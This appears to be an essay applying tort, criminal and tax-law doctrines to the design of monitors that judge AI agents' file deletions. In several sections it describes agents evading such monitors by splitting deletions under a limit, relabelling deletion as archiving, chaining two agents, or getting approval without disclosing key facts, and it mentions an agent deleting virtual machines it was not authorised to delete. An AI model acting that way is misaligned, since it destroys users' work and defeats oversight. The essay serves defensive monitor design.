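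In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores unloading a ship carelessly let a hoisting rope catch some boards, and one fell into the hold. It struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that a reasonable person might have expected a falling board to do some damage, but not to cause a spark. The English Court of Appeal held the charterers liable for the whole loss because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness. This rule required a decision about which consequences were direct, but not about what kind of harm the fire was. The Privy Council, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), later remarked that negligent people were not responsible for consequences that were not direct, "whatever that may mean".

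New York's highest court took a different approach in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928). Two railroad guards jostled a man as he boarded a train, and he dropped a small parcel wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and a weighing scale some distance down the platform toppled onto Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, ruled against her, holding that conduct is negligent only towards people it foreseeably endangers. The guards may have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but towards Palsgraf their conduct was "not negligence at all".

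Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so the guards had been negligent and the remaining issue was proximate cause. In his view, courts set the limits of proximate cause for reasons of convenience, policy and rough justice. He would have let the jury's verdict for Palsgraf stand.

Witt and Savige, in *Foreseeability Conventions* (2023), point out that the two judges relied on different descriptions of the same events. Hardly anyone would foresee that helping a man with a parcel onto a train would set off fireworks and injure a woman many feet away, but almost anyone would foresee that careless railroad staff might injure passengers on a platform.

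In 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected *Polemis* in a case usually called *The Wagon Mound*, after the ship involved. According to a case brief, *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock Eng. Co., Ltd*, the ship was about 600 feet from a Sydney wharf where workers were welding when its crew carelessly discharged a large quantity of furnace oil. The oil spread to the wharf and later caught fire, probably when molten metal from the welding landed on floating cotton waste. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also clogged the dock's slipways, but the dock's owners made no claim for that minor damage.

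The Privy Council held that the defendant was not liable for the fire. It thought it unjust to hold someone liable for every direct consequence of a careless act, however grave and unforeseeable, merely because the act foreseeably did some trivial damage. Under *Polemis*, if two people suffered the same unforeseeable damage and only one also suffered some foreseeable damage, only that person could recover for the unforeseeable part, which the court thought made no sense. The court also warned against hindsight, since "after the event even a fool is wise". It concluded that a defendant should answer only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

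The same fire led to the opposite result five years later in *Miller Steamship Company, Pty., Ltd. v. Overseas Tankship (U.K.), Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1966). The owners of two damaged ships sued, and the Privy Council found for them. This time the evidence showed that furnace oil could catch fire on water, though only in exceptional circumstances, and that a competent ship's engineer should have known this. The court held that a reasonable person may ignore a small risk only with a good reason, such as the expense of avoiding it. There was no such reason here, because stopping the discharge would have cost nothing and saved the oil.

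Both courts described the harm as damage by fire, so the level of detail does not explain the difference. The evidence differed partly because the claimants had different interests. If the dock's owners had argued that the fire was foreseeable, the defendant could have defeated their claim by replying that the owners' own welders should have foreseen it. They argued instead that the spilled liquid must have been petrol, because furnace oil would not have burned, and the Privy Council treated this as strong confirmation of the finding against them. The shipowners had done no welding, so they were free to argue that the danger was obvious. A finding about what was foreseeable can therefore depend on who supplied the evidence.

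### Four harms, each with two descriptions

Once liability depends on the kind of harm, someone has to decide how broadly to describe that kind. Let *b* be a broad description of a harm and *n* a narrower one, so that whenever *n* is true, *b* is true too. Then the narrow harm can never be more probable than the broad one:

P(*n* | conduct) ≤ P(*b* | conduct)

If a court calls a harm foreseeable when its probability exceeds some threshold, and the threshold lies between these two probabilities, the choice of description decides the case. Describing the harm in more detail can only make it less foreseeable. Anyone could foresee that something might go wrong, but no one could foresee a burn of exactly this shape at exactly this minute. Describing the conduct in more detail can make the harm either more or less foreseeable. A burn seems unlikely if the conduct is described as "left a manhole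 open", but quite likely if it is described as "left lit paraffin lamps beside an open manhole where children might play".

That was the situation in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a tent with four lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, came to explore, and the younger knocked a lamp into the hole. Its paraffin leaked, vaporized and exploded. Flames shot up thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. Experts agreed that no one would have expected such an explosion.

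The Scottish courts ruled against the boy. They accepted that a child might foreseeably burn himself on a lamp, but considered an explosion a different kind of event. The House of Lords reversed this decision. Lord Guest saw an explosion as simply one way paraffin could burn someone. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion too fine, since it would compensate a boy who tipped the lamp over himself but not a boy hurt when it exploded in his face. Lord Reid held that a defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable, not if it is merely worse.

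Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone in a factory knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to see where the cover had gone. After a minute or two, the heat broke down the cover and released water, which turned to steam and threw molten liquid out of the bath. The liquid burned Doughty, who had come to deliver a message.

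His lawyer relied on *Hughes*. He argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash someone, and that an eruption was another way for the liquid to escape and cause burns. The court refused to describe the harm so broadly. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, called it "quite unrealistic" to treat the accident as a variant of splashing.

The judges identified real differences between the cases. The lamp in *Hughes* was a known source of danger, whereas nobody had reason to suspect the cover. Lord Justice Diplock added that, given what people knew at the time, the employer would not have been liable even for immersing the cover deliberately. These are good reasons for the result, but they concern whether anyone was careless about an eruption, not whether burns from an eruption differ in kind from burns from a splash.

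*Tremain v Pike* (1969) raised the same issue about disease. A herdsman on a farm with too many rats caught Weil's disease, a rare infection, from rats' urine. The judge found that the herdsman's employers had not been negligent. He added that the disease was entirely different in kind from the foreseeable effects of rats, such as bites and food poisoning. If the judge had described the harm as illness caused by rats, it would have been of a foreseeable kind.

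The Court of Appeal made the opposite choice in *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* (1998), a case about a derelict boat that the council had left beside a block of flats for over two years. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort* report, the council knew about the boat and had planned to remove it. Two boys aged 13 and 14 tried to repair it, propping it up with a car jack and some wood. It fell on the older boy, Justin Jolley, and injured his spine. Lord Woolf could not accept that anyone would have foreseen an accident to boys working under a propped-up boat. The court accepted only that younger children might climb on the boat and fall through the rotten wood.

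The House of Lords restored the award to Jolley. It described the risk broadly, as the chance that a child might "meddle with the boat at the risk of some physical injury", which covers both falling through the wood and being crushed underneath. *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), a summary of the judgment, quotes this description. It also notes that the council gained nothing by leaving the boat there, and that foreseeability "does not denote a fixed point on the scale of probability". A court can therefore vary how likely a harm must be to count as foreseeable, as well as how broadly it describes the harm.

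| Case | Broad description of the harm | Narrow description of the harm | Description used by the final court | Result for the injured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hughes* | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Burns from an explosion of paraffin vapour | Broad | Won |
| *Doughty* | Burns from liquid escaping from the bath | Burns from a chemical eruption below the surface | Narrow | Lost |
| *Tremain* | Illness caused by rats | Weil's disease from rats' urine | Narrow | Lost |
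| *Jolley* | Injury to children meddling with an abandoned boat | Crushing of a boy working under a boat he had propped up | Broad | Won |

Both descriptions in each row are true. The claims in *Hughes* and *Jolley* would have failed under the narrow descriptions. The broad descriptions would have removed one obstacle for the claimants in *Doughty* and *Tremain*, who would still have had to prove carelessness.

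### Harm within the risk

Many American lawyers try to solve this problem by looking at why the conduct was wrongful. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. The can does not explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was negligent because it might explode, so a death from a cut falls outside that risk.

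The same idea explains *Gorris v Scott*, an English decision from 1874. A shipowner ignored a legal requirement to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost his claim because the law required pens to prevent contagious disease, not drowning.

In the disk case, deleting the directory without checking was careless because somebody might still need the files, and the colleague's loss falls within that risk. Suppose instead that the deletion set off an alert, and an administrator tripped on the way to answer it. The deletion might also be a factual cause of the fall, but the risk of a fall was not what made the deletion careless.

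Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, objects that this test gives no answer until someone has described the risk. He calls this the multiple description problem, and argues that it is worse than ordinary vagueness because the risk has too many true descriptions, each of which may be clear. Witt and Savige illustrate the objection with the *Kinsman Transit* case, about a ship that broke loose from its dock in Buffalo, New York, in 1959. It drifted downriver and hit another ship and then a drawbridge, and the wreckage dammed the river and flooded property for miles upstream. Careless mooring created a risk of collisions and a risk of property damage. The flooding was property damage but not a collision, so the answer depends on which risk the court names.

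Moore's objection is right about the test on its own, but *Gorris* shows that a law's purpose can answer it. A judge could have described the risk of carrying unpenned sheep as "loss of livestock at sea", which includes drowning, but the purpose of the law ruled that description out. A written rule with a stated purpose therefore leaves less room to choose a description than a general duty to be careful. A monitor's policy could state that a ban on deleting other people's files exists to prevent the loss of work they still need, so that the monitor doesn't have to infer the purpose.

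The test also has trouble with cases where the kind of harm was predictable but it came about in a bizarre way, because the test compares the risk only with the final result. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, argues that the test does not fit courts' decisions, which depend on whether a harm happened as one of the foreseeable risks played out, before the resulting hazards had dissipated. This explains *Doughty*, where any danger of a splash had passed a minute or more before the eruption. A monitor could likewise trace how a loss would come about as well as name it.

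### How courts settle on a level of detail

In *Proximate Cause Untangled* (2021), Mark Geistfeld replies to the objection. He argues that people group risks into broad categories instead of thinking about them in unlimited detail, and that American law relies on this by leaving proximate cause to juries. A parent who warns a child about a lamp is thinking of burns, and would not put vapour explosions in a separate category. The legal scholar Donal Nolan, who reviewed the paper for the online law journal Jotwell, found this part of the argument particularly helpful. He accepts that a jury still has to make a judgement, but sees nothing unusual in that.

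Geistfeld's reply explains *Hughes* better than *Doughty*, where experienced judges thought splashes and eruptions obviously belonged to different categories. It also works best for familiar dangers. Most people have a settled idea of what a fire can do, but it is less clear whether they would put losing a cached file and losing a year of results in the same category. Experiments could show how people group such losses, but not which grouping a policy should use.

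Witt and Savige agree with Moore that foreseeability has no definite meaning in the abstract, but they argue that it works anyway because courts have developed conventions for particular kinds of case. Some conventions set how much detail a description should include. Under others, a whole class of harms counts as foreseeable or unforeseeable, so nobody has to argue about it again.

How specifically courts describe a harm depends on the purpose of the area of law. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's crankshaft late, and the mill's owners sued for their lost profits. The court held that a party who breaks a contract must pay for an unusual loss only if the other side had communicated the special circumstances that made it likely. Contract law uses this narrow description because the parties can discuss unusual risks and agree who will bear them. Strangers cannot make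 such agreements before an accident, so accident law describes harm more broadly.

Criminal law describes the harm even more narrowly, to prevent unduly harsh punishment. After an explosion at a chewing gum factory killed six workers, New York's highest court ruled that the particular explosion was not foreseeable enough for a criminal conviction, although the owners knew that the dust in the building could explode. Witt and Savige think the same facts would have led to substantial civil liability.

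The best-known convention for a whole class of harms is the eggshell skull rule, which makes a careless person liable even if the victim was unusually fragile. In one Iowa case, a man with heart disease suffered minor injuries in a road accident and died of a heart attack six days later. The rule treats all harm to a person's body as one kind, even injuries as different as a bruise and a heart attack. It therefore settles how broadly to describe bodily harm, but not damage to land and buildings.

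Judge Henry Friendly used several conventions in *Kinsman*. Following *Palsgraf*, he asked whether careless mooring endangered the people who sued, not whether anyone could have foreseen a dam made of two ships and a drawbridge. He found that it did, because they all owned property downstream of the dock. He ruled out any claim by a patient whose doctor could not cross the broken bridge, without discussing foreseeability, because the patient was outside the area of the accident. A later panel used the general rule against recovering purely financial losses to reject a claim by the owners of grain stuck on a ship.

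Moore anticipated this kind of defence. He replies that a conflagration is also a fire, a hot fire and a yellow fire, and that different conventions may apply to the same event and give conflicting answers. He adds that many of the categories people use are morally arbitrary. Witt and Savige answer that each side proposes a description that suits it, and the judge or jury chooses only between these descriptions, based on the purpose of that area of law. Their choice then guides later cases.

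This is a convincing account of how courts reach decisions, but it does not show that they choose the better description. Conventions also differ between places, and New York once treated the spread of a fire to a second building as unforeseeable while other states treated it as foreseeable. Conventions also work poorly when events are unusual or people disagree about the purpose of the law. Witt and Savige's example is a police officer's claim against DeRay Mckesson, who led a protest at which somebody else threw a hard object and injured the officer. One group of federal judges described the harm as an injury at an unreasonable protest and thought it foreseeable. A dissenting judge described it as an assault on an officer by a third party and thought it unforeseeable. Another judge suggested avoiding the dispute with a rule that professional rescuers cannot sue over the emergencies they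 respond to, but the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to apply it.

### When someone else makes a choice in between

Mckesson had not thrown anything, so his case also raises the problem of intervening choices. The classic account, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), draws on ordinary speech and decided cases. Hart and Honoré held that a free, informed and voluntary human act breaks the causal chain, so that the person who acted is the cause and whatever came earlier is background. An extraordinary coincidence also breaks the chain.

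The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who places a bomb against a prison wall to free inmates, knowing that it will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it because he wants to see an explosion, and the guard is killed. On the usual view, the bomber has not legally caused the guard's death. The harm-within-the-risk test would give the opposite answer, because the guard died in the way the bomber expected.

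A later act breaks the chain of causation only if the person who intervened acted without coercion or a legal duty to act, and the defendant did not supply the motive. The intervener must usually also have intended the harm or been reckless about it. A young child's act does not break the chain, so the Post Office in *Hughes* remained responsible even though the boys played with the lamp.

Joel Feinberg, who named the accordion effect, objected that even a fully voluntary act can have another person's conduct among its causes. People provoke, tempt and persuade one another, and everyone describes the results in causal terms. In his view, the more expectable the later act was, the less reason there is to say that it broke the causal chain, whether or not it was voluntary. This view is compatible with his limit on the accordion effect, because someone can cause another person's act without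 performing it.

Courts have moved some way towards Feinberg's position. In *The Wagon Mound*, the Privy Council said that a defendant should not escape liability for indirect damage if he could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events. Cardozo ruled that "danger invites rescue", so someone who negligently endangers one person is also liable to a rescuer who gets hurt. American courts also treat later medical negligence as a foreseeable result of injuring someone. They once treated crimes by third parties as unforeseeable, but now usually consider the circumstances, especially if the defendant's conduct was careless because it gave criminals an opportunity. Hart and Honoré's principle remains a good starting point, but it is a weak defence for someone whose job was to guard against the other person's choice.

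These rules help with the earlier example of two AI agents. The first reads the note and moves the colleague's directory to a temporary folder, and the second later empties that folder. On Hart and Honoré's account, the second agent's action does not break the causal chain, because the agent did not know what it was deleting. Feinberg's account gives the same result, because systems routinely empty temporary folders and the deletion was therefore entirely expectable. A monitor could therefore block the move as an act that exposes the only copy to deletion, without deciding whether software can make a free choice.

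The requirement that an intervening choice be informed also matters for human approval. If the agent asks the developer, "May I clear some old files from the scratch area?" and she agrees, she has chosen freely but without knowing about the note, so her approval should not shift responsibility for the loss to her. A monitor should treat an approval as covering only the facts that the agent disclosed when it asked.

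### Judging before the harm has happened

A court describes a harm that has already happened, whereas a monitor that rules on a command before it runs has only possible harms to consider. Its designer therefore has to list in advance the losses that matter and decide how broadly to describe each one, which courts do over many cases. For data, the eggshell rule suggests treating any loss of files that somebody still needs as one kind of harm, whatever the files contain and however they disappear. An agent that checked only a directory's name and size could easily have foreseen the loss of "files that somebody still needs", though not of "a colleague's final experimental results".

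A description that broad fits nearly every deletion to some extent, so the monitor also needs a way to decide which risks are worth acting on. One way, taken from the second *Wagon Mound* decision, is to weigh the likelihood and severity of the loss against the burden of avoiding it. An agent can look inside a directory in a few seconds, so a small chance of destroying months of work is enough reason to require that check, though not necessarily to prohibit the deletion.

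Other parts of the law are less useful to a monitor. Witt and Savige's answer to Moore depends on two opposing parties, each with a reason to expose the other's selective description. A monitor usually gets its information from the agent and the user, who are both trying to finish the task, while the colleague whose files are at risk doesn't know that a decision is being made. A designer could have a second model argue for whoever would bear the loss. This might help with a misleading description, but the second model couldn't ask that person whether a backup exists. The two *Wagon Mound* cases show how much difference the missing evidence can make.

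Courts' restriction of liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen also should not carry over to a monitor's decision about whether to block an action. Courts adopted it partly because it is unfair to hold people liable for consequences they could not have anticipated. Blocking a command does not punish the agent, so it is not unfair for the monitor to use facts the agent could not have known. If the monitor can see from a backup log that no other copy exists, it should stop the deletion in the uninformed variant too. Foreseeability is more relevant to scoring the monitor afterwards, because a tester who knows that the results were irreplaceable may mark an approval as an obvious mistake even when nothing in the monitor's input suggested that they were.

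Finally, a court has to leave the loss with either the injured person, if it finds the harm unforeseeable, or the defendant, if it finds the harm foreseeable. A monitor can often prevent the loss by pausing to ask the owner, though this causes a delay. The monitor is therefore justified in describing irreversible harms more broadly than a court would, and in using narrow descriptions only for harms that are easy to undo.

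## Legal rules on intended results and on acts split into parts

Negligence law deals mostly with unintended harm, but for serious crimes a court usually has to decide what the defendant intended or knew. It could easily face the closeness problem, which philosophers have not solved. Lawmakers and judges have largely avoided that problem by treating a result that someone knows is almost certain much like an intended one. They have also developed rules for people who get around a prohibition by dividing an act into harmless-looking parts or giving it a harmless name.

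### Four mental states

The *Model Penal Code* grades culpability by four mental states. It defines them differently depending on whether they concern a result of someone's conduct or the circumstances in which he acts.

| Mental state | Towards a result | Towards a circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is his conscious object to cause it | He is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists |
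| Knowledge | He is aware that it is practically certain | He is aware of it |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | The same |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | The same |

For recklessness and negligence, the person's behaviour must also fall grossly below the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

In the informed variant of the disk case, the agent had read that there was no other copy of the results, so it destroyed them knowingly. In the uninformed variant, it acted recklessly if it realized the files might matter and deleted them anyway. If it didn't realize they might matter but should have, it was at most negligent.

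The difference between the two columns matters when someone drafts a policy. The informed agent, whose object was to free space, does not break a rule against "purposely causing the loss of another person's results", because the loss is a result and was not its object. The same agent does break a rule against "purposely deleting files that are another person's only copy", because the lack of a backup is a circumstance, and being aware of a circumstance is enough. The same reversal occurred in the causal models when a modeller merged two variables into one. Replacing "purposely" with "knowingly" removes it, since the informed agent then breaks both rules.

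The *Model Penal Code* also limits what a person can gain by not looking. A person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes it does not. An agent that strongly suspected the directory was the only copy, and so avoided opening the text file, would count as knowing. An agent with no suspicion would not count as knowing, so a policy can cover it only through a rule about negligence or a duty to check.

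### Virtual certainty in English law

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. Knowing that death will result is not a separate ground for conviction, so judges had to decide whether foresight could count as intention, and they tried several thresholds. In the 1975 case of *Hyam*, a woman burned down a rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but they differed on whether she had to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, as probable or as a serious risk.

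The current rule comes from *Nedrick* (1986), in which a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. The House of Lords approved the rule in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the prosecution accepted that he did not want to injure him seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter, because that phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Where the defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, a jury may find intention only if

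- death or serious injury was virtually certain to result, barring some unforeseen intervention, and
- the defendant appreciated this.

The rule avoids the closeness problem because it does not depend on how anyone divides the means from the harm. Foot's potholers could say that they wanted only to blow the fat man into small pieces, but they knew that he would die. The Law Commission of England and Wales gives a simpler example in its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), in which someone pushes a person off a high cliff without intending to kill him. A jury does not have to decide in either case whether the death was part of the plan.

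A jury *may* find intention when both conditions hold, but it does not have to, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal held that a judge had been wrong to tell jurors that they must. The Law Commission defended this discretion in 2006 as "the price of avoiding complexity", but the legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth object that nothing tells a jury when to decline. Some discretion is tolerable for a jury, which decides only one case, but a monitor decides thousands. If its policy merely permitted it to treat a foreseen loss as intended, similar deletions would get different verdicts.

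### What the rule costs

The rule counts all virtually certain deaths as intended, so it removes the distinction that the doctrine of double effect was meant to protect. The tactical bomber is as certain as the terror bomber that civilians will die, so under the rule both intend the deaths. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has to argue that one act was justified and the other was not.

Pain relief raises the same difficulty. At the trial of the doctor John Bodkin Adams in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor may do whatever is proper and necessary to relieve pain, even if it incidentally shortens life. Usually the drug carries only a risk of shortening life, so the virtual-certainty rule does not apply. But if a doctor knows that the necessary dose will hasten death, the rule would allow a jury to find that she intended to kill. Adams's judge avoided that conclusion by asking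 whether the treatment was proper. That test also explains why a jury convicted another doctor, Nigel Cox, of attempted murder in 1992. He had injected a dying patient with potassium chloride, which stops the heart and does not relieve pain.

The Court of Appeal considered a nearly certain death in 2000, when surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins. The surgeons knew that the operation would kill the weaker twin and that both would die without it. Two of the three judges concluded that the surgeons would intend the weaker twin's death in the legal sense, but the court held the operation lawful on other grounds. It seems right for a monitor's policy to use the same two steps, classifying every nearly certain loss as serious and then deciding separately whether permission or an emergency justifies it. A monitor that skips the second step will block an administrator's approved deletion of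 expired records, because the deletion is certain to destroy data.

The threshold also misses grave risks. Suppose a terrorist plants a bomb and a member of the bomb disposal team dies trying to defuse it. The House of Lords accepted that the terrorist might not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, so a murder conviction might fail. This did not trouble the judges, because a manslaughter conviction can still bring a life sentence. A monitor with only one prohibited category has no such fallback. Under this rule, an agent that thought it 70% likely that no backup existed would not have intended the loss, so the policy would need a separate rule about risk to stop the agent.

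### Matching the harm to the intention

Knowing that someone intended something does not settle whether he intended the harm that occurred. As Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, point out, every human action is intended under some description, since otherwise it would not be an action at all. An intention is about a type of event, such as "hitting that man", while the harm is a particular event. The law therefore has to ask whether the particular harm is an instance of the type. If *H* is the type intended and *h* the harm that occurred:

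intentionally caused *h* → caused *h* ∧ intended *H* ∧ *h* is an instance of *H*

Hurd and Moore imagine someone who throws a rock at one person and breaks another person's window instead. He intended to injure someone, and a broken window is not an instance of that, so he did not break it intentionally. An English court reached this result on similar facts in *R v Pembliton* (1874), quashing a conviction for malicious damage. For knowledge and recklessness, the harm must likewise be of the type that the person foresaw or whose risk he ignored.

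This is the criminal law's version of the dispute about harm within the risk, but here lawyers have less choice of description. They can describe the risks of careless mooring in many ways, whereas the type of result intended has to come from the defendant's own mind. A defendant can still intend several types at once. In a Prussian case from 1859, a timber merchant named Rosahl hired a labourer named Rose to kill a man called Schliebe. Rose waited in the dusk and shot a passer-by whom he mistook for Schliebe. He intended both "Schliebe's death" and "the death of the man in front of me", and the death that occurred matched only the second description. The court convicted both men, treating the mistake as irrelevant.

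Section 2.03 of the American template would give the same answer for Rose by stating which mismatches do not matter. If the actual result falls outside what the person had in mind, the crime still stands when

- the only difference is that a different person or different property suffered, or that the harm he had in mind was more serious, or
- the harm is of the same kind as the one he had in mind, and is not too remote or accidental to bear on his liability.

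The list resolves most of the matching problem by stipulating that a result still matches if it harms a different person or thing than intended, or does less harm than planned. But the phrase "the same kind" can still be read broadly or narrowly, as in the cases about burns and explosions.

English murder law goes further and allows a conviction when the harm caused is more serious than the harm intended. Someone who intends serious injury and causes death commits murder, even if he never foresaw that the victim might die. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) provisionally proposes separating first-degree murder, for an intention to kill, from second-degree murder, for an intention to cause serious injury. The commission expects to publish its final report in 2028.

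A result must match what a person intended to count as intentional, but a match is not enough. In a well-known example that Ward and colleagues use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis intended this type of result, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he was not carrying out his plan when he hit him. Courts have a maxim that no intended harm is too remote, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not impose liability when the harm happens in a way that is freakish compared with the defendant's plan.

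Section 2.03 disregards whether the person or property harmed was the intended one, and copying that rule into a monitor would do damage. Shooting the wrong man does not excuse a killer, because he was not allowed to shoot the intended victim either. But the user in OpenAI's report had authorized an agent to delete three named virtual machines, and it deleted three others. A monitor that treated "different property" as a detail would approve the deletion as the kind of thing the user had asked for. The monitor should ignore the target's identity if the intended act was already prohibited, but should treat it as decisive if only permission made that act acceptable.

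### Applying legal intention to AI agents

These rules assume a defendant with a mind. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so laws that depend on intention could let the people who use them escape liability. They recommend objective standards, such as requiring reasonable care or presuming that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

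English judges once applied a similar objective presumption to people. In 1960, a man drove off with a policeman clinging to his car and killed him, and the House of Lords held that the driver must be taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the decision, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. The presumption is easier to defend in a monitor than in a criminal court, because blocking a command is not a punishment, whereas it is unfair to convict someone of murder for a thought he did not have.

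*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers design agents to refuse orders to break certain important laws, and that the law treat agents as having duties even if they have no rights. Many important laws have a mental element, so checking whether an agent complied requires a substitute for intention. Ward and colleagues' definition would be a poor substitute because it deliberately excludes side effects. Under that definition, a man who burns his garage for the insurance money does not intend to destroy the car he knows will burn with it. Under the American template, he destroys the car knowingly, which is enough for many offences. Knowledge is also easier for a monitor to assess, because the monitor can often see what the agent read.

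### Splitting cash transactions

The virtual-certainty rule assumes that one act causes the harm, but people can divide an act so that no part breaks a rule. For example, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer may avoid a report by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. Two rules deal with this by joining the parts in different ways.

One rule on split transactions applies regardless of anyone's purpose. If a bank knows that several cash deposits in a single business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together and file a report when the total exceeds $10,000. The rule will also cover some innocent customers, such as a shopkeeper who makes two deposits on a busy Saturday, but the only consequence for them is that the bank files a report.

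The other rule makes it a crime, called structuring, to break up a transaction to evade the report. It applies even when the deposits are made on different days or at different banks. Under this rule, deposits count as one only if the customer split them for that purpose, so people who simply handle moderate amounts of cash don't break it.

Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino explained that it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He plainly meant to prevent a report, but the statute at that time punished only "willful" violations. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors also had to prove he knew it was illegal to split up transactions for this purpose. The majority thought people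 could have reasons for avoiding a report that were not obviously wicked, such as fear of burglary.

Congress changed the law within the year. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the defendant knew structuring was a crime, but they must still prove that he acted to evade a bank's report, which he can hardly do without knowing that banks file such reports. This rule is sensible because purpose distinguishes a divided transaction from a series of small ones, while ignorance of the law doesn't change what the person was doing.

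Purpose is hard to infer from a pattern of acts, however. In 2013, federal agents seized more than $35,000 from the bank account of a family supermarket in Michigan because its deposits were regularly below $10,000. The owner, Terry Dehko, had kept them small because his insurance did not cover larger losses of cash. The government returned the money after he sued. In 2019, Congress restricted such seizures by the tax authorities to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

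The two rules suggest different responses for a monitor. Suppose a policy requires approval before an agent deletes more than 10 gigabytes. The monitor can total the deletions over the whole trajectory and ask the user for approval once the total passes the limit, without accusing the agent of anything. Before it reports the agent for evasion, it should require evidence that the agent split the deletions to avoid the limit, because an agent that clears a cache one folder at a time also makes many small deletions.

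### Substance over form

Tax law has dealt for longer with acts that meet every word of a rule. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If her company had simply given her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a new company and had the shares transferred to it as a corporate "reorganization", which was tax-free. The new company did nothing except hold the shares and pass them to her, and she dissolved it a few days later.

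Each step was real and met the statute's definition, but the Supreme Court taxed her as if she had received a dividend. It accepted that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes, and asked whether what she did, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". A reorganization was supposed to reorganize a business, and this one had no business purpose. In the court below, Judge Learned Hand had written that a sentence may mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes".

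On this approach, a court does not treat a step as separate if it does nothing except earn a favourable label. A wish to save tax is not enough to condemn a taxpayer, and Gregory's motive would not have mattered if her new company had run a business. The weakness is that a judge has to decide what the statute was for. The purpose of "reorganization" was fairly clear, but many words lack such a clear purpose. A monitor would likewise need a policy that makes the purpose of its terms clear. It could disregard a step labelled "archiving" if the archive was a folder that the agent deleted a minute later, provided the policy included the reason archiving is allowed, which is that it keeps files available.

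### Three tests for joining steps

American courts later developed the step-transaction doctrine, which treats formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes. They use three tests. The table applies them to an example where one agent moves the colleague's directory into a temporary folder on the same disk and a second agent later empties that folder.

| Test | The steps count as one if | The moved directory |
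|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | At the first step, there was a binding commitment to take the later one | One act if a clean-up was already scheduled and nobody could cancel it |
| End result | The steps were parts of a single plan from the outset, aimed at the final result | One act if the first agent moved the files so that the clean-up would delete them |
| Mutual interdependence | The earlier step would have been pointless without the later one | One act if the task was to free space, since moving files within a disk frees none; separate if it was to tidy the scratch area |

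The binding-commitment test is the narrowest and most predictable. It protects anyone who remained free to stop, so people can escape it by leaving the last step formally open. The end-result test is harder to escape because an informal plan is enough to trigger it. It also depends most on evidence of intention.

Two disputes over McDonald's restaurants show how much that evidence matters. In each, franchise owners exchanged their restaurants for McDonald's shares and sold nearly all of them within months. In 1982, a federal appeals court treated one exchange and sale as a single transaction because the owners had wanted cash from the start. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the Tax Court treated the steps as separate because it found that the owners had not intended to sell when they received the shares. A monitor that compared only the sequences of events could not have told the two cases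 apart.

Mutual interdependence is the most promising test for a monitor because it depends less on the agent's reasoning. The monitor can check what the first step achieved by itself for the user's task. If it achieved nothing, the agent was probably relying on a later step, and the monitor should judge the two together. The test can still fail when a step has a small use of its own. Tidying the scratch area is a real benefit, so the move counts as a separate act even if the agent had read the note. The monitor then has to judge the move by the danger it created itself, as a court would in a negligence case.

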